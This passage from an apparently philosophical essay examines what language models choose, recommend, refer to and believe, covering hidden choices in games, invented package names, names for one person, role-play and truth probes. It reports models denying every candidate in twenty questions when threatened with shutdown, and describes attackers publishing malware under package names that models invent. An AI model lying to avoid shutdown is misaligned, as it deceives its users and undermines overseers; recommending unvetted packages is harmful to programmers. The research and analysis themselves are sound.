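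According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default instead of deleting it, and OpenAI lets developers keep its models' reasoning. So the claim that language models can't keep a secret choice is too broad. Whether a model can do so depends on whether the surrounding software preserves a private record and whether the model writes its choice there.

Writing down a choice also gives a model something to lie about. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, made three models write their selected object in a labelled field on every turn of a twenty-questions game. They then copied the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. When the instructions contained no threat, no model denied all the candidates. When the instructions said that losing would lead to a shutdown, Qwen-3-235B did so in 42% of games and Gemini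 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. The researchers call these denials deception, but their measure uses only the yes-or-no answers. A model that wrote a new object in the field and then truthfully answered "no" about that object would also count as deceptive.

Rhyming couplets provide evidence that a model can select something in advance without writing it anywhere. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) summarises the result. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote the second line, its internal activity contained a pattern that stood for "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues altered this pattern, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words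 leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen turn this into a definition with two conditions. An internal representation of a word counts as a plan if it causes the model to produce that word later and to produce earlier text that prepares for it. Finding the word in the network's activity is not enough, because a network can carry information it never uses. By this standard, the largest Qwen-3 models they tested plan over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" makes the model more likely to write "an" than "a". In couplets, altering the activity at the end of the first line could change the rhyme, but the words leading up to the new rhyme did not suit it any better than the original words had.

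Other studies of rhyme disagree about how common such plans are. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could steer the rhyme by making changes at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the coming rhyme is readable at the line break in larger models. In the small models tested in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), changes at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, but the same changes just before the rhyming word redirected it. That study also notes that the Anthropic researchers found representations of a planned word in only about half of their poems. Larger models seem to plan more, but we can't assume that a model has planned any given rhyme.

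The rhyme result is compatible with Shkolnikov's argument, because the carrot line is in the visible text and every run that starts with that line reaches the line break in the same state. But the result rules out the stronger claim that a model can't have selected anything it hasn't written. A large model might likewise select "planet" as soon as it processes the invitation to play hangman.

For there to be a word the model has chosen, a record must single out one word at the time in question, either in text that the model can use or in its internal activity, and that record must control the later answers. Researchers can test this by replacing "planet" with "puzzle" on the notepad, or by making the corresponding change inside the network. A model that has really made a choice should then start saying that the word contains a Z, and should reveal "puzzle" at the end. If only the revealed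 word changes, the record did not affect how the model answered the questions.

### Packages that nobody has written

Programmers often use packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. They can install a package from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, with a single command that includes its name. Language models that write code often include such commands, and some of the names don't belong to any package.

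In a study for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, and there were 205,474 different invented names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Of the invented names, 81% were each produced by only one model.

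Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, and the one model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Giving the models retrieved information lowered the rate to 11.5%.

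The same invented names keep recurring, so they are not random strings. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and each of the five models produced the same 104 of them. Those 104 make up less than 5% of the names but about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the same misleading names from similar training text, or may overapply the same naming patterns.

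Establishing that a name is empty takes some care. Python programs often import a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, "import cv2" is correct code, although the package is called opencv-python. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted some correct names of this kind as inventions, along with some real packages missing from an out-of-date list.

Let N be one of the names that really are empty. Existential generalisation would allow this step:

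The model recommends package N.

So ∃x (x is a package ∧ the model recommends x).

The premise is true in the ordinary sense, and the conclusion is false if N is the only package the model recommends. Here "recommends" behaves like "hunts" rather than "caught". If N(x) means "x is a package registered under the name N", we can write the premise so that it requires no package:

The model recommends that ∃x (N(x) ∧ the user installs x)

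This is the same treatment that allowed Le Verrier to believe in Vulcan without there being a planet. (It leaves open whether a model's words refer to the packages that do exist.) There is still something for a quantifier outside the recommendation to range over, namely names:

∃s (s is a name ∧ the model tells the user to install the package called s)

Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, so an attacker can collect the package names that models invent, publish harmful code under one of them and wait for programmers to install it.

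### When someone registers the name later

Churilov checked the registries again in November 2026 and found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names in the six months or so since the models invented them. At least one of the new packages contained malware, and another was an empty placeholder. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the rest.

Suppose a model recommended N on 25 April and someone registered a package under N on 20 July. Was the April recommendation about that package?

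One reason to say yes is that an install command fetches whatever the registry lists under N when the user runs it. A programmer who saved the April answer and ran the command in August would get the July package. We could therefore take the recommendation to mean "install whatever is called N when you run this", and the July package fits that description.

But a thought can fit someone without being about them, as the case of the shortest spy showed, and the same seems true of the model's recommendation. In April, nothing connected the model with the July package, which did not yet exist. If somebody else had registered the name first for a completely different program, the same recommendation would have fitted that program instead. The causation also runs the wrong way, as it did for the mythical witch Meg, since an attacker picks N because models already use it. So the April command installs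 the July package if someone runs it late enough, but the April recommendation was not about that package.

The same model might recommend N again in August. By then a package called N exists, so checking the registry supplies the premise that free logic requires, ∃x (x = N). Yet the model's weights haven't changed, and it produces the name for the same reasons as in April. If the July package contains malware, a victim will naturally say "The model recommended malware". This fairly describes what the victim installed, but it is misleading if it suggests that the model picked out a harmful program, because "malware" is the victim's description and corresponds to nothing that led the model to N. A model that looked N up and read the package's page, or a later model trained on text about the package, would be different because it would have a connection with the package itself.

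Some recommendations of an unregistered name may still be about a real package. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. The similar spelling alone does not show that a model was recommending the registered package. But if the rest of the code calls that package's functions, it is reasonable to say that the model recommended it and got its name wrong, as people do with one another's names.

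Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malware packages that the registries later removed. A person can recommend a restaurant without knowing that it has closed, and the recommendation is still about that restaurant. If a model learned one of these names from text about the original package, its recommendation could be about that package in the same way. If it put the name together from familiar parts, the match is a coincidence. The registries' records don't show which happened.

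The date of the check therefore matters when counting invented names. To train models to stop inventing packages, Spracklen and others used the registry to sort real names from invented ones, and they warn that an attacker could make an invented name count as real by registering it before the check. Churilov avoids this mistake by comparing when each package was created with when the model produced its name, so a package that appeared afterwards doesn't make the earlier output a correct recommendation.

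## One person under two names: what a language model's facts are attached to

The French DJ David Guetta has also released music as Jack Back. When researchers asked the language model Pythia-12B for David Guetta's occupation, it answered "DJ", but when they asked for Jack Back's, it answered "actor". The case resembles that of Ruth, who accepts a sentence about Hesperus and rejects the same sentence about Phosphorus. But Ruth has settled opinions about what she takes to be two stars, while the model may have confused Jack Back with someone else or guessed without any information about that name.

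### Changing only the name

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked these questions as part of RedirectQA, a test that changes only the name in a question. The names come from Wikipedia, where a reader who looks up "NYT" lands on the article "The New York Times". The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database of details such as people's occupations and birthplaces. They asked about each fact under the title of the Wikipedia article, and again under one or more of the names that redirect to it. RedirectQA contains 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names, with two wordings of each question.

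A pair counts as consistent if the model is right under both names or wrong under both. So a model that calls someone a plumber under one name and a painter under the other is consistent, as long as he is neither. The table shows how the 13 models did on each type of name. (Some pairs belong to more than one type.)

| Type of name | Example | Pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | 4,928 | highest |
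| Common errors | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 | usually in between |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | 8,667 | lowest |

Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Longer versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they contain more clues to who or what they name. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones of the same family, but none was consistent throughout.

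In an earlier trial of 14,489 pairs, switching from the article title to the other name changed whether Pythia-12B was right in 23.7% of cases. Most of these changes were for the worse. Of the 7,106 pairs the model got right under the article title, it got about 40% wrong under the other name. It was right only under the other name in 608 pairs. RedirectQA includes an example of this last kind, in which Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro played baseball but gave the correct sport, soccer, when he was called "Pepillo II".

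Pythia dates from 2023 and the version of GPT-4o mini in the study from July 2024, so we can't infer from the figures how often the best current models fail in this way.

If a model stored a separate set of facts for each name, its accuracy should depend on how often the name in the question appeared in its training text, and not on how often the same person appeared under other names. Nishida and colleagues checked this for the ten models whose training text is public. Accuracy rose with the total number of mentions under all names, even when they held the frequency of the name itself fixed. For Pythia-12B, this correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the frequency of the name when they held the total fixed. Both correlations are small, but they suggest that what a model learns under one name helps it somewhat under others. Part of the effect may come from names that share words, since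 text about "Guetta" could help with a question about "David Guetta" without helping with one about "Jack Back".

### Changing the language

Translating a question usually changes the names in it as well. Kripke's Pierre fails to connect "Londres" with "London", and a multilingual model could fail in the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages, which make 136 pairs of languages. For each pair they measured consistency as:

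facts the model gets right in both languages ÷ facts it gets right in at least one

If a model gets 60 facts right in French and 50 in Japanese, including 40 that it gets right in both, its consistency is 40/70, or 0.57. Facts it gets wrong in both languages don't count.

The researchers also measured alignment, which is how often the model can translate a name from one language into the other, averaged over both directions. They measured it for the subject of each fact, such as France, and for the answer, such as Paris. Language pairs with better alignment also had better consistency. In every model, the correlation was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for answers.

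A correlation like this could arise because a model trained on a lot of Spanish is good at both tasks in Spanish. The researchers also improved consistency by adding a name, which is more informative. When they asked in Japanese about the capital of France, for example, they put "France" in brackets after the Japanese name. For the largest OLMo model, which learned mainly from English text, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.56 and consistency from 0.39 to 0.55. For the largest Gemma model, which learned from many languages, consistency rose only from 0.78 to 0.83. The added name contains no information about the capital of France, so if the answer improves, the model must already have had the fact in some form and failed to produce it under the Japanese name alone.

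The gap between languages seems much smaller in 2026 models, at least in the best ones. *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions in nine languages, includes scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in seven of the languages on one part of the test, MedExpQA, with an older open model for comparison.

| Model | English | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
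|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 50.7 | 20.0 |

On a harder part, drawn from a test called MMLU-Pro, the newer models also scored lower in Zulu than in English. GPT-5.4 fell from 73.3% to 62.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 77.3% to 68.0%.

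These scores set limits on how consistently a model answers the same question in two languages, though they don't measure that consistency directly. The MedExpQA scores are multiples of 1/75, which suggests 75 questions. If so, GPT-5.4 got 68 right in English and 68 in Zulu, and at least 61 of these must be the same questions. By Liu and colleagues' measure, its consistency is therefore at least 61/75, or 0.81. Qwen2.5 got 64 right in English and 15 in Zulu, so its consistency is at most 15/64, or 0.23. A low figure may have nothing to do with names, because *HealMed* translates the whole question and a model may not understand the Zulu.

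### Why the answer changes

There are at least three possible explanations of why Pythia-12B answered "actor" for Jack Back:

- Missing link: the model does not treat "Jack Back" and "David Guetta" as names of one person.
- Failed retrieval: it does link the names, but a question about Jack Back doesn't bring up what it learned about Guetta. People have this trouble too. Someone may know that Charles Dodgson was Lewis Carroll and still draw a blank when asked what Dodgson wrote.
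- No stable answer: its answer would also change if the name stayed the same and we changed something trivial, such as the wording.

Nishida and colleagues looked for missing links by asking Pythia-12B whether two names belong to the same thing, using questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" They also included false pairs, made by changing a letter in one name or substituting the name of something similar. The model accepted only 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones. That averages 52%, and guessing would give 50%, so we can learn almost nothing from its answers about which names it links. Some of the false pairs also seem unfair, since a name with one wrong letter may just be another misspelling of the original. The model recognised initialisms about as often as long names, although initialisms cause far more trouble in questions about facts.

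Translation is a better test of the link, because a model that translates the Japanese name for France as "France" has connected the two. In Liu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B could translate at least one of the names in a fact in over 99% of cases, but it answered correctly in both languages in only 60%. This gap suggests failed retrieval but doesn't establish it, because a model could pass the translation test by translating only "Paris", without connecting the two names for France. The other 40% also include facts that the model doesn't know in any language.

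Researchers can also look for the link inside the network. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gave five older models sentences that mention people, places and teams, and tested whether the internal activity for mentions of one thing formed a cluster separate from the clusters for other things. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 when the names for one thing varied. Very different names were harder. Llama 2 7B scored about 0.5 for names as different as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", which belong to the same basketball team. Sentences about one team tend to resemble each other, so the clusters may partly reflect the topic, a clue that is missing from a bare question about Jack Back's occupation.

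No single test separates the three explanations, but a combination would. The table shows what we should expect in the Guetta case.

| Explanation | Reworded question about Jack Back | "Is Jack Back David Guetta?" | Question that begins "Jack Back is David Guetta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing link | still "actor" | no | "DJ" |
| Failed retrieval | still "actor" | yes | "DJ" |
| No stable answer | varies | either | may be "DJ", since the question now contains the familiar name |

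The identity question also needs pairs of names that belong to different people, because otherwise a model that accepts every pair would seem to link them all. The rewording test needs to compare individual answers. Nishida and colleagues found much the same overall pattern with their second wording, but the model may still have answered differently about Jack Back each time. If answers change as often between two wordings as between two names, the changes can't be attributed to the names.

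"Actor" may just be Pythia-12B's guess when it has to give an occupation for an unfamiliar name. The model correctly described Stan Coveleski as a baseball player, but again answered "actor" for the common misspelling "Stan Covaleski". This is weak evidence, since it rests on only two examples.

### What an ascriber may report

Suppose the model keeps answering "DJ" when asked about David Guetta, however we word the question. If we treat such answers as evidence of belief, we can give the notional report "The model believes that David Guetta is a DJ". But we can't replace "David Guetta" with "Jack Back" in that report, because our evidence concerns only the name "David Guetta".

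A relational report, such as "The model believes of David Guetta that he is a DJ", does allow the swap. But, as with Ruth, the reader can't tell from the report which name will produce the answer.

Reports that a model lacks a belief need even more care. A tester who used only the Wikipedia title might conclude that Pythia-12B doesn't know what sport José García Castro played, but the model gives the right sport when he is called Pepillo II. In Kaplan's terms, a test that uses one name for each person can show only that the model lacks the belief under that name, not under every name. This matters when a test is meant to show that a model doesn't have some piece of information.

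How we should report the model's answer about "Jack Back" depends on what explains it. If the model lacks the link between Jack Back and Guetta and its answer is stable, "The model believes that Jack Back is an actor" is a fair notional report. If retrieval failed, it is better to report that the model has the information about Guetta but doesn't produce it under this name. If the answer isn't stable, the model has no belief about Jack Back's occupation, and we should report only its outputs and how often each occurs.

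### Whether the model's words refer to Guetta

A relational report also needs a connection between the model and the man himself. The model's use of his name is the natural candidate, but philosophers disagree about whether names in a model's output refer to anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words may well refer to things in the world. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, describes their main example. Luke reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he repeats it. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, and the sentence is false, because Gödel proved the result. Luke has still said something false about Peano, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers who used it for that mathematician. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so if that history is enough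 for Luke to refer to Peano, it may be enough for a model.

Ostertag objects that the history of a word connects it with too many things. People have always used "water" in the presence of H2O, but oxygen was always present too, so history alone can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. This seems to be a problem about how a community's word first gets its reference. A model might still inherit a reference that the community has already settled.

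His other objection is harder to answer. On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, I am not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, roughly an intention to be part of a linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that models have even this intention.

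Inheritance can't explain every case, because models can also introduce new names. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training text uses it for him. But it might refer to Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. GPT-4 also may not have settled on anyone, just as a model playing twenty questions may not have settled on an object.

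Their other example avoids this doubt because each new name has something to refer to, unlike the names of invented software packages. A model makes a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the names don't get their reference from the user who wrote the prompt or the person who reads the answer. The names would still refer, they say, if the prompt had come about by chance, with no user behind it. Readers can make sense of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" even if the wind has blown it into the sand, but that doesn't make the marks meaningful. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the model itself has beliefs and intentions, as interpretationism would allow. Much of the argument depends on their judgement about the accidental prompt, which someone who thinks of models as elaborate printing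 presses may not share.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that meaning requires intentions and that models have none of the right kind. To show that intentions matter, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and declares, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that, but what she said still seems false because she meant the animal. They argue that this applies to all words, since any string of letters could mean many different things. Sita's intention can be unconscious, as long as she has a concept of the animal and that concept explains why she used the word.

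According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing in a model plays this role. The software encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, and training teaches the model only which fragments of text tend to follow others. People find the output meaningful because they treat it as if a competent speaker had written it, much as they might see a sentence in an ant's trail. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, and they agree that people can learn a great deal by relying on it.

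The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of the calculation. Sakata and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B starts with the same kind of mixture for "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the American state, but has clearly separated the two by its eighth layer. So a model's internal states can distinguish two meanings of one word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a pattern of numbers doesn't refer to a country just because it differs from another pattern, and that one could interpret both in countless ways. But the same seems true of patterns of activity in a brain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves hold that a person's implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. If that is the standard, we need experiments on what a model's internal states track and how they affect its output to decide whether the model meets it.

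Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book proposes that a system's name for something refers to the main source of the information the system received under that name in training. "Jack Back" would then refer to Guetta if most of what the model read under that name came from him, even if the model never linked it with his other name, and "Jack Back is an actor" would be a false statement about Guetta. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source for the name, a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule that assigns one source to each spelling, but it is weaker against a rule that also considers context, as Llama 2's treatment of "Georgia" suggests the rule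 should.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) criticise the broader practice of inferring that models lack minds from descriptions of how they work. The fact that a model predicts text does not imply that it is *just* a text predictor, any more than Michael Jordan's being a basketball player implies that he is nothing else. A more careful sceptic might argue that text prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this. And if "everything" leaves out understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

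Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is not a simple case of this mistake, because it includes a separate premise about what meaning requires. But they also write that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between fragments of text, because that is what training teaches them to predict. Cappelen and Dever's criticism applies to this claim, since training a system on one task can give it abilities that are not included in the task's description.

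Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind, since children and adults make bizarre mistakes too. So the answer "actor" is not a reason to deny that Pythia-12B has beliefs about Guetta, just as Ruth's mistake about Phosphorus doesn't show that she has no beliefs about Venus.

An ascriber who doesn't want to assume that the model's words refer to anyone can write, "Asked about David Guetta by that name, the model answers 'DJ'." This works because "David Guetta" is the ascriber's own name for the man. The phrase "by that name" also means that a reader can't replace "David Guetta" with "Jack Back".

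## Role-play: whose belief a model's statement expresses

A language model asked to play Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing anything about DNA. It will also state that species change through natural selection and that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that physicists of the time thought filled all of space. Biologists still accept natural selection, but physicists abandoned the aether early in the twentieth century, and the same model will state this when asked outside the role.

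We can read everything the model says as Darwin as if it began with "according to the character". The position after those words is opaque. "According to the character, children inherit traits through some hereditary material" is true, and that material is DNA, but "According to the character, children inherit traits through DNA" is false, because the character has never heard of DNA. Existential generalisation also fails, since "According to the character, the aether carries light" is true although there is no aether. What follows the prefix also doesn't have to be something anyone believes. According to the story of Little Red Riding Hood, a wolf can talk, but neither the storyteller nor the audience thinks so.

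The prefix is unspoken, so it can be hard to tell whether it applies. For example, the model would say that species change through natural selection with or without the role.

### Disquotation and a speaker who is acting

Disquotation lets us infer a belief from a competent speaker's sincere and reflective assent. In the Darwin case, the model uses "light" and "aether" as other English speakers do, so if its words mean anything, it counts as a competent speaker. It can also reflect, in the sense that it can write pages of reasoning about what Darwin would have said. But that reasoning only improves its performance as Darwin, as rehearsal improves an actor's.

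The sentence must not contain words like "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. "The aether carries light" meets this condition, but "I have never heard of DNA" does not, because it is true if "I" refers to Darwin and false if "I" refers to the model. We would have to know whose statement it is before we could use it as evidence of anyone's belief.

The inference fails here because it requires sincerity, a condition Kripke meant to exclude acting. The strengthened principle, which treats a lack of assent as a lack of belief, doesn't help either. It applies only to speakers who are not reticent, and a model playing Darwin has to keep quiet about DNA. So we cannot use disquotation to conclude either that the model believes in the aether or that it doesn't.

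There is some evidence that models can tell assertion from performance in other speakers. It comes from a test based on a puzzle raised by the philosopher G. E. Moore. A sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but it is absurd to assert, because anyone who asserts something vouches for believing it. In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues asked 12 models whether it made sense for a pupil, Robin, to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version, Robin is speaking sincerely. In the other, she is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment. Reading aloud raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. For a sentence with nothing odd about it, the share rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively.

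This doesn't show when a model's own output is an assertion. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that the models work out what Robin must believe. Some models named Moore in most of their reasoning and seemed to be applying a rule they had learned about such sentences.

### Inside a model that plays Darwin

If we can't rely on what the model says, we might look at its internal activity. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did this with truth probes, which are probes trained to tell true sentences from false ones. They trained each probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and set its scale so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then tested statements of several kinds for 15 characters, ten of them historical figures. These are the main kinds, with Sturgeon and colleagues' examples for Darwin:

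| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The researchers gave the models their roles in several ways. The least intensive were written instructions and a list of facts about the character's life. The researchers also trained models on 300 answers in the character's voice. A more intensive method, called open character training, trains the model on a written description of the character's voice and outlook, and then on texts in which the character reflects on itself.

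For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious on many other subjects. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on false statements that fit the role. For the misaligned model, these statements included denials of historical atrocities, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others.

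| Training | Rise in truth score | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The challenge was always "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A model trained on 300 answers to play Darwin withdrew its claim about the aether but stayed in character, replying that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The lightly trained models still maintained 64.9% of the true statements that their characters would have accepted, so a general tendency to back down does not fully explain the withdrawals.

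So light training changed the model's statements much more than it changed the probe's readings, and Sturgeon and colleagues found the same for written instructions and lists of facts. Open character training went further, also making the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. After that much training, it is less clear that "according to the character" still belongs in front of the model's statements.

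The probe's readings need careful interpretation. Even after light training, the false statements that fit the role averaged 0.43, where an ordinary falsehood scores 0, but most of that was there before the training. Claims about the aether sound plausible, and the probe may respond partly to how likely a sentence is to appear in text. The researchers also took their readings from statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the probe might have measured how the network assesses a user's claim. However, the results were much the same when they moved the statements to the model's own part.

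### A model trained on reports about itself

Darwin is plainly a role, but the helpful assistant that users normally talk to may be one too. On one view, the network is a predictor that works out what the assistant would say, and it may know things the assistant doesn't. On another, the trained network contains nothing besides the assistant that could have beliefs.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports experiments designed to separate these views. Qwen3 is both a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba and the name of the assistant that users meet. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents, which said that Qwen3 believes something and that the belief is false. One set, for example, said that Qwen3 wrongly believes that lipoic acid is not a cofactor (a helper molecule) for a certain enzyme. The researchers then asked the model eight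 questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the subject itself. They varied the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), sometimes telling the model it was Qwen3 and sometimes that it was Claude.

If X is the false claim, the documents support "Qwen3 believes that X" but not X. A truthful assistant should therefore reject X whether it is called Qwen3 or Claude. A predictor should affirm X when it has to produce Qwen3's answers and reject X when it has to produce Claude's. A model that accepted the documents and took itself to be Qwen3 would have to accept "X is false, but I believe that X", which closely resembles Moore's sentence. A predictor avoids this problem because it attributes the belief to the character while knowing that X is false.

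After training, the model reported under every prompt that Qwen3 had the false belief. It stated the falsehood as true more often when the prompt called it Qwen3, and most often when the prompt told it to role-play Qwen3. The effect was much weaker for beliefs that could hurt a user, such as the belief that the toxic gas nickel carbonyl forms only at high temperatures. When the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them, the model reported Qwen3's belief but did not adopt it. The exceptions included the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, already a common misconception, which the model was just as likely to affirm when told that it was Claude.

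Another test resembles the example of Darwin's ignorance of DNA. The researchers taught the model facts from 2025, and also that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A good predictor of Qwen3's answers should therefore say, when answering as Qwen3, that it doesn't know those facts. The model did so in 5% of answers when the prompt called it Qwen3, 2% when the prompt called it Claude, and 17% when the prompt told it to role-play Qwen3.

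The researchers call this a negative result overall and conclude that the model mostly behaves as if it is Qwen3. That seems right. The model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as the documents described, which would explain why an explicit request for role-play had the largest effect. A pure predictor would also express harmful beliefs as readily as others, unless it rated them less plausible. The experiments give little evidence of a separate predictor with its own beliefs, at least in this model.

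### Anna's cup and the user's mistake

A model that plays a role has to keep what the character believes separate from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied a simpler version of this task in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

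They found that two parts of the network's activity have different functions. One, which they call a slot, holds a colour. When they replaced its contents with those from a text with a different colour, the network's answer changed to that colour. A slot they had located using questions about Anna's belief worked almost as well on questions about the real cup, so the slot does not determine whether the colour is the one Anna believes the cup to be or the one it actually is.

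The other part, the router, is active at the point of the question and selects between belief and reality. The researchers copied it from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. The answer to a question about the cup then changed from its real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, and was never the colour from the other text. In the model OLMo-2 7B, removing the router for belief reduced correct answers about Anna from 96% to zero.

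In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han report that models use much the same router for beliefs, paintings, films, hypothetical cases and the past. A network may therefore process "Anna believes" and "according to the character" in similar ways. But the experiments don't test opacity, because they vary a cup's colour and not how it is described. A test of opacity would need two descriptions of the cup, such as "the cup" and "Ben's present", with Anna knowing only one of them. The belief in these cases is also Anna's, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the network itself has beliefs.

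Models can still lose track of whose belief is in question. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues found in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) that models often failed to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false. Models averaged 54.4% accuracy on first-person belief tasks and 80.7% on third-person ones.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested the same problem on ten newer models that anyone can download. Their questions had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true. The gap grew to 50 points when "vaguely remember" replaced "believe". With "seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate when X was false.

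This is probably because the models were answering a different question, whether X is true. That also explains the reversal, since a model that finds X to be true will tend to deny that the user doubts it. The models were right about only 25.1% of the false beliefs when their written reasoning checked the facts, compared with 75.8% when it didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and similar verbs. So these models can usually report the user's belief, but often ignore the words "I believe that". Someone who takes Darwin's statement about the aether as the model's own view makes a similar mistake, by ignoring the words "according to the character".

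### What a truth probe can settle

A truth probe does not rely on the model's statements, so it seems to avoid the problem of sincerity, but we still have to know what it detects. *Still no lie detector for language models* reported that two early methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. According to Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, one of these failures was on negated sentences. They add that a probe might detect how widely people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would think.

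Schouten and colleagues also tested how probe scores depend on the surrounding text, using older models with 7 and 13 billion weights. If a text describes a picture of four children playing in water, the score for "The children are wet" should rise. The scores changed in response to such information, but they often also changed when the preceding sentence was irrelevant or consisted of random characters.

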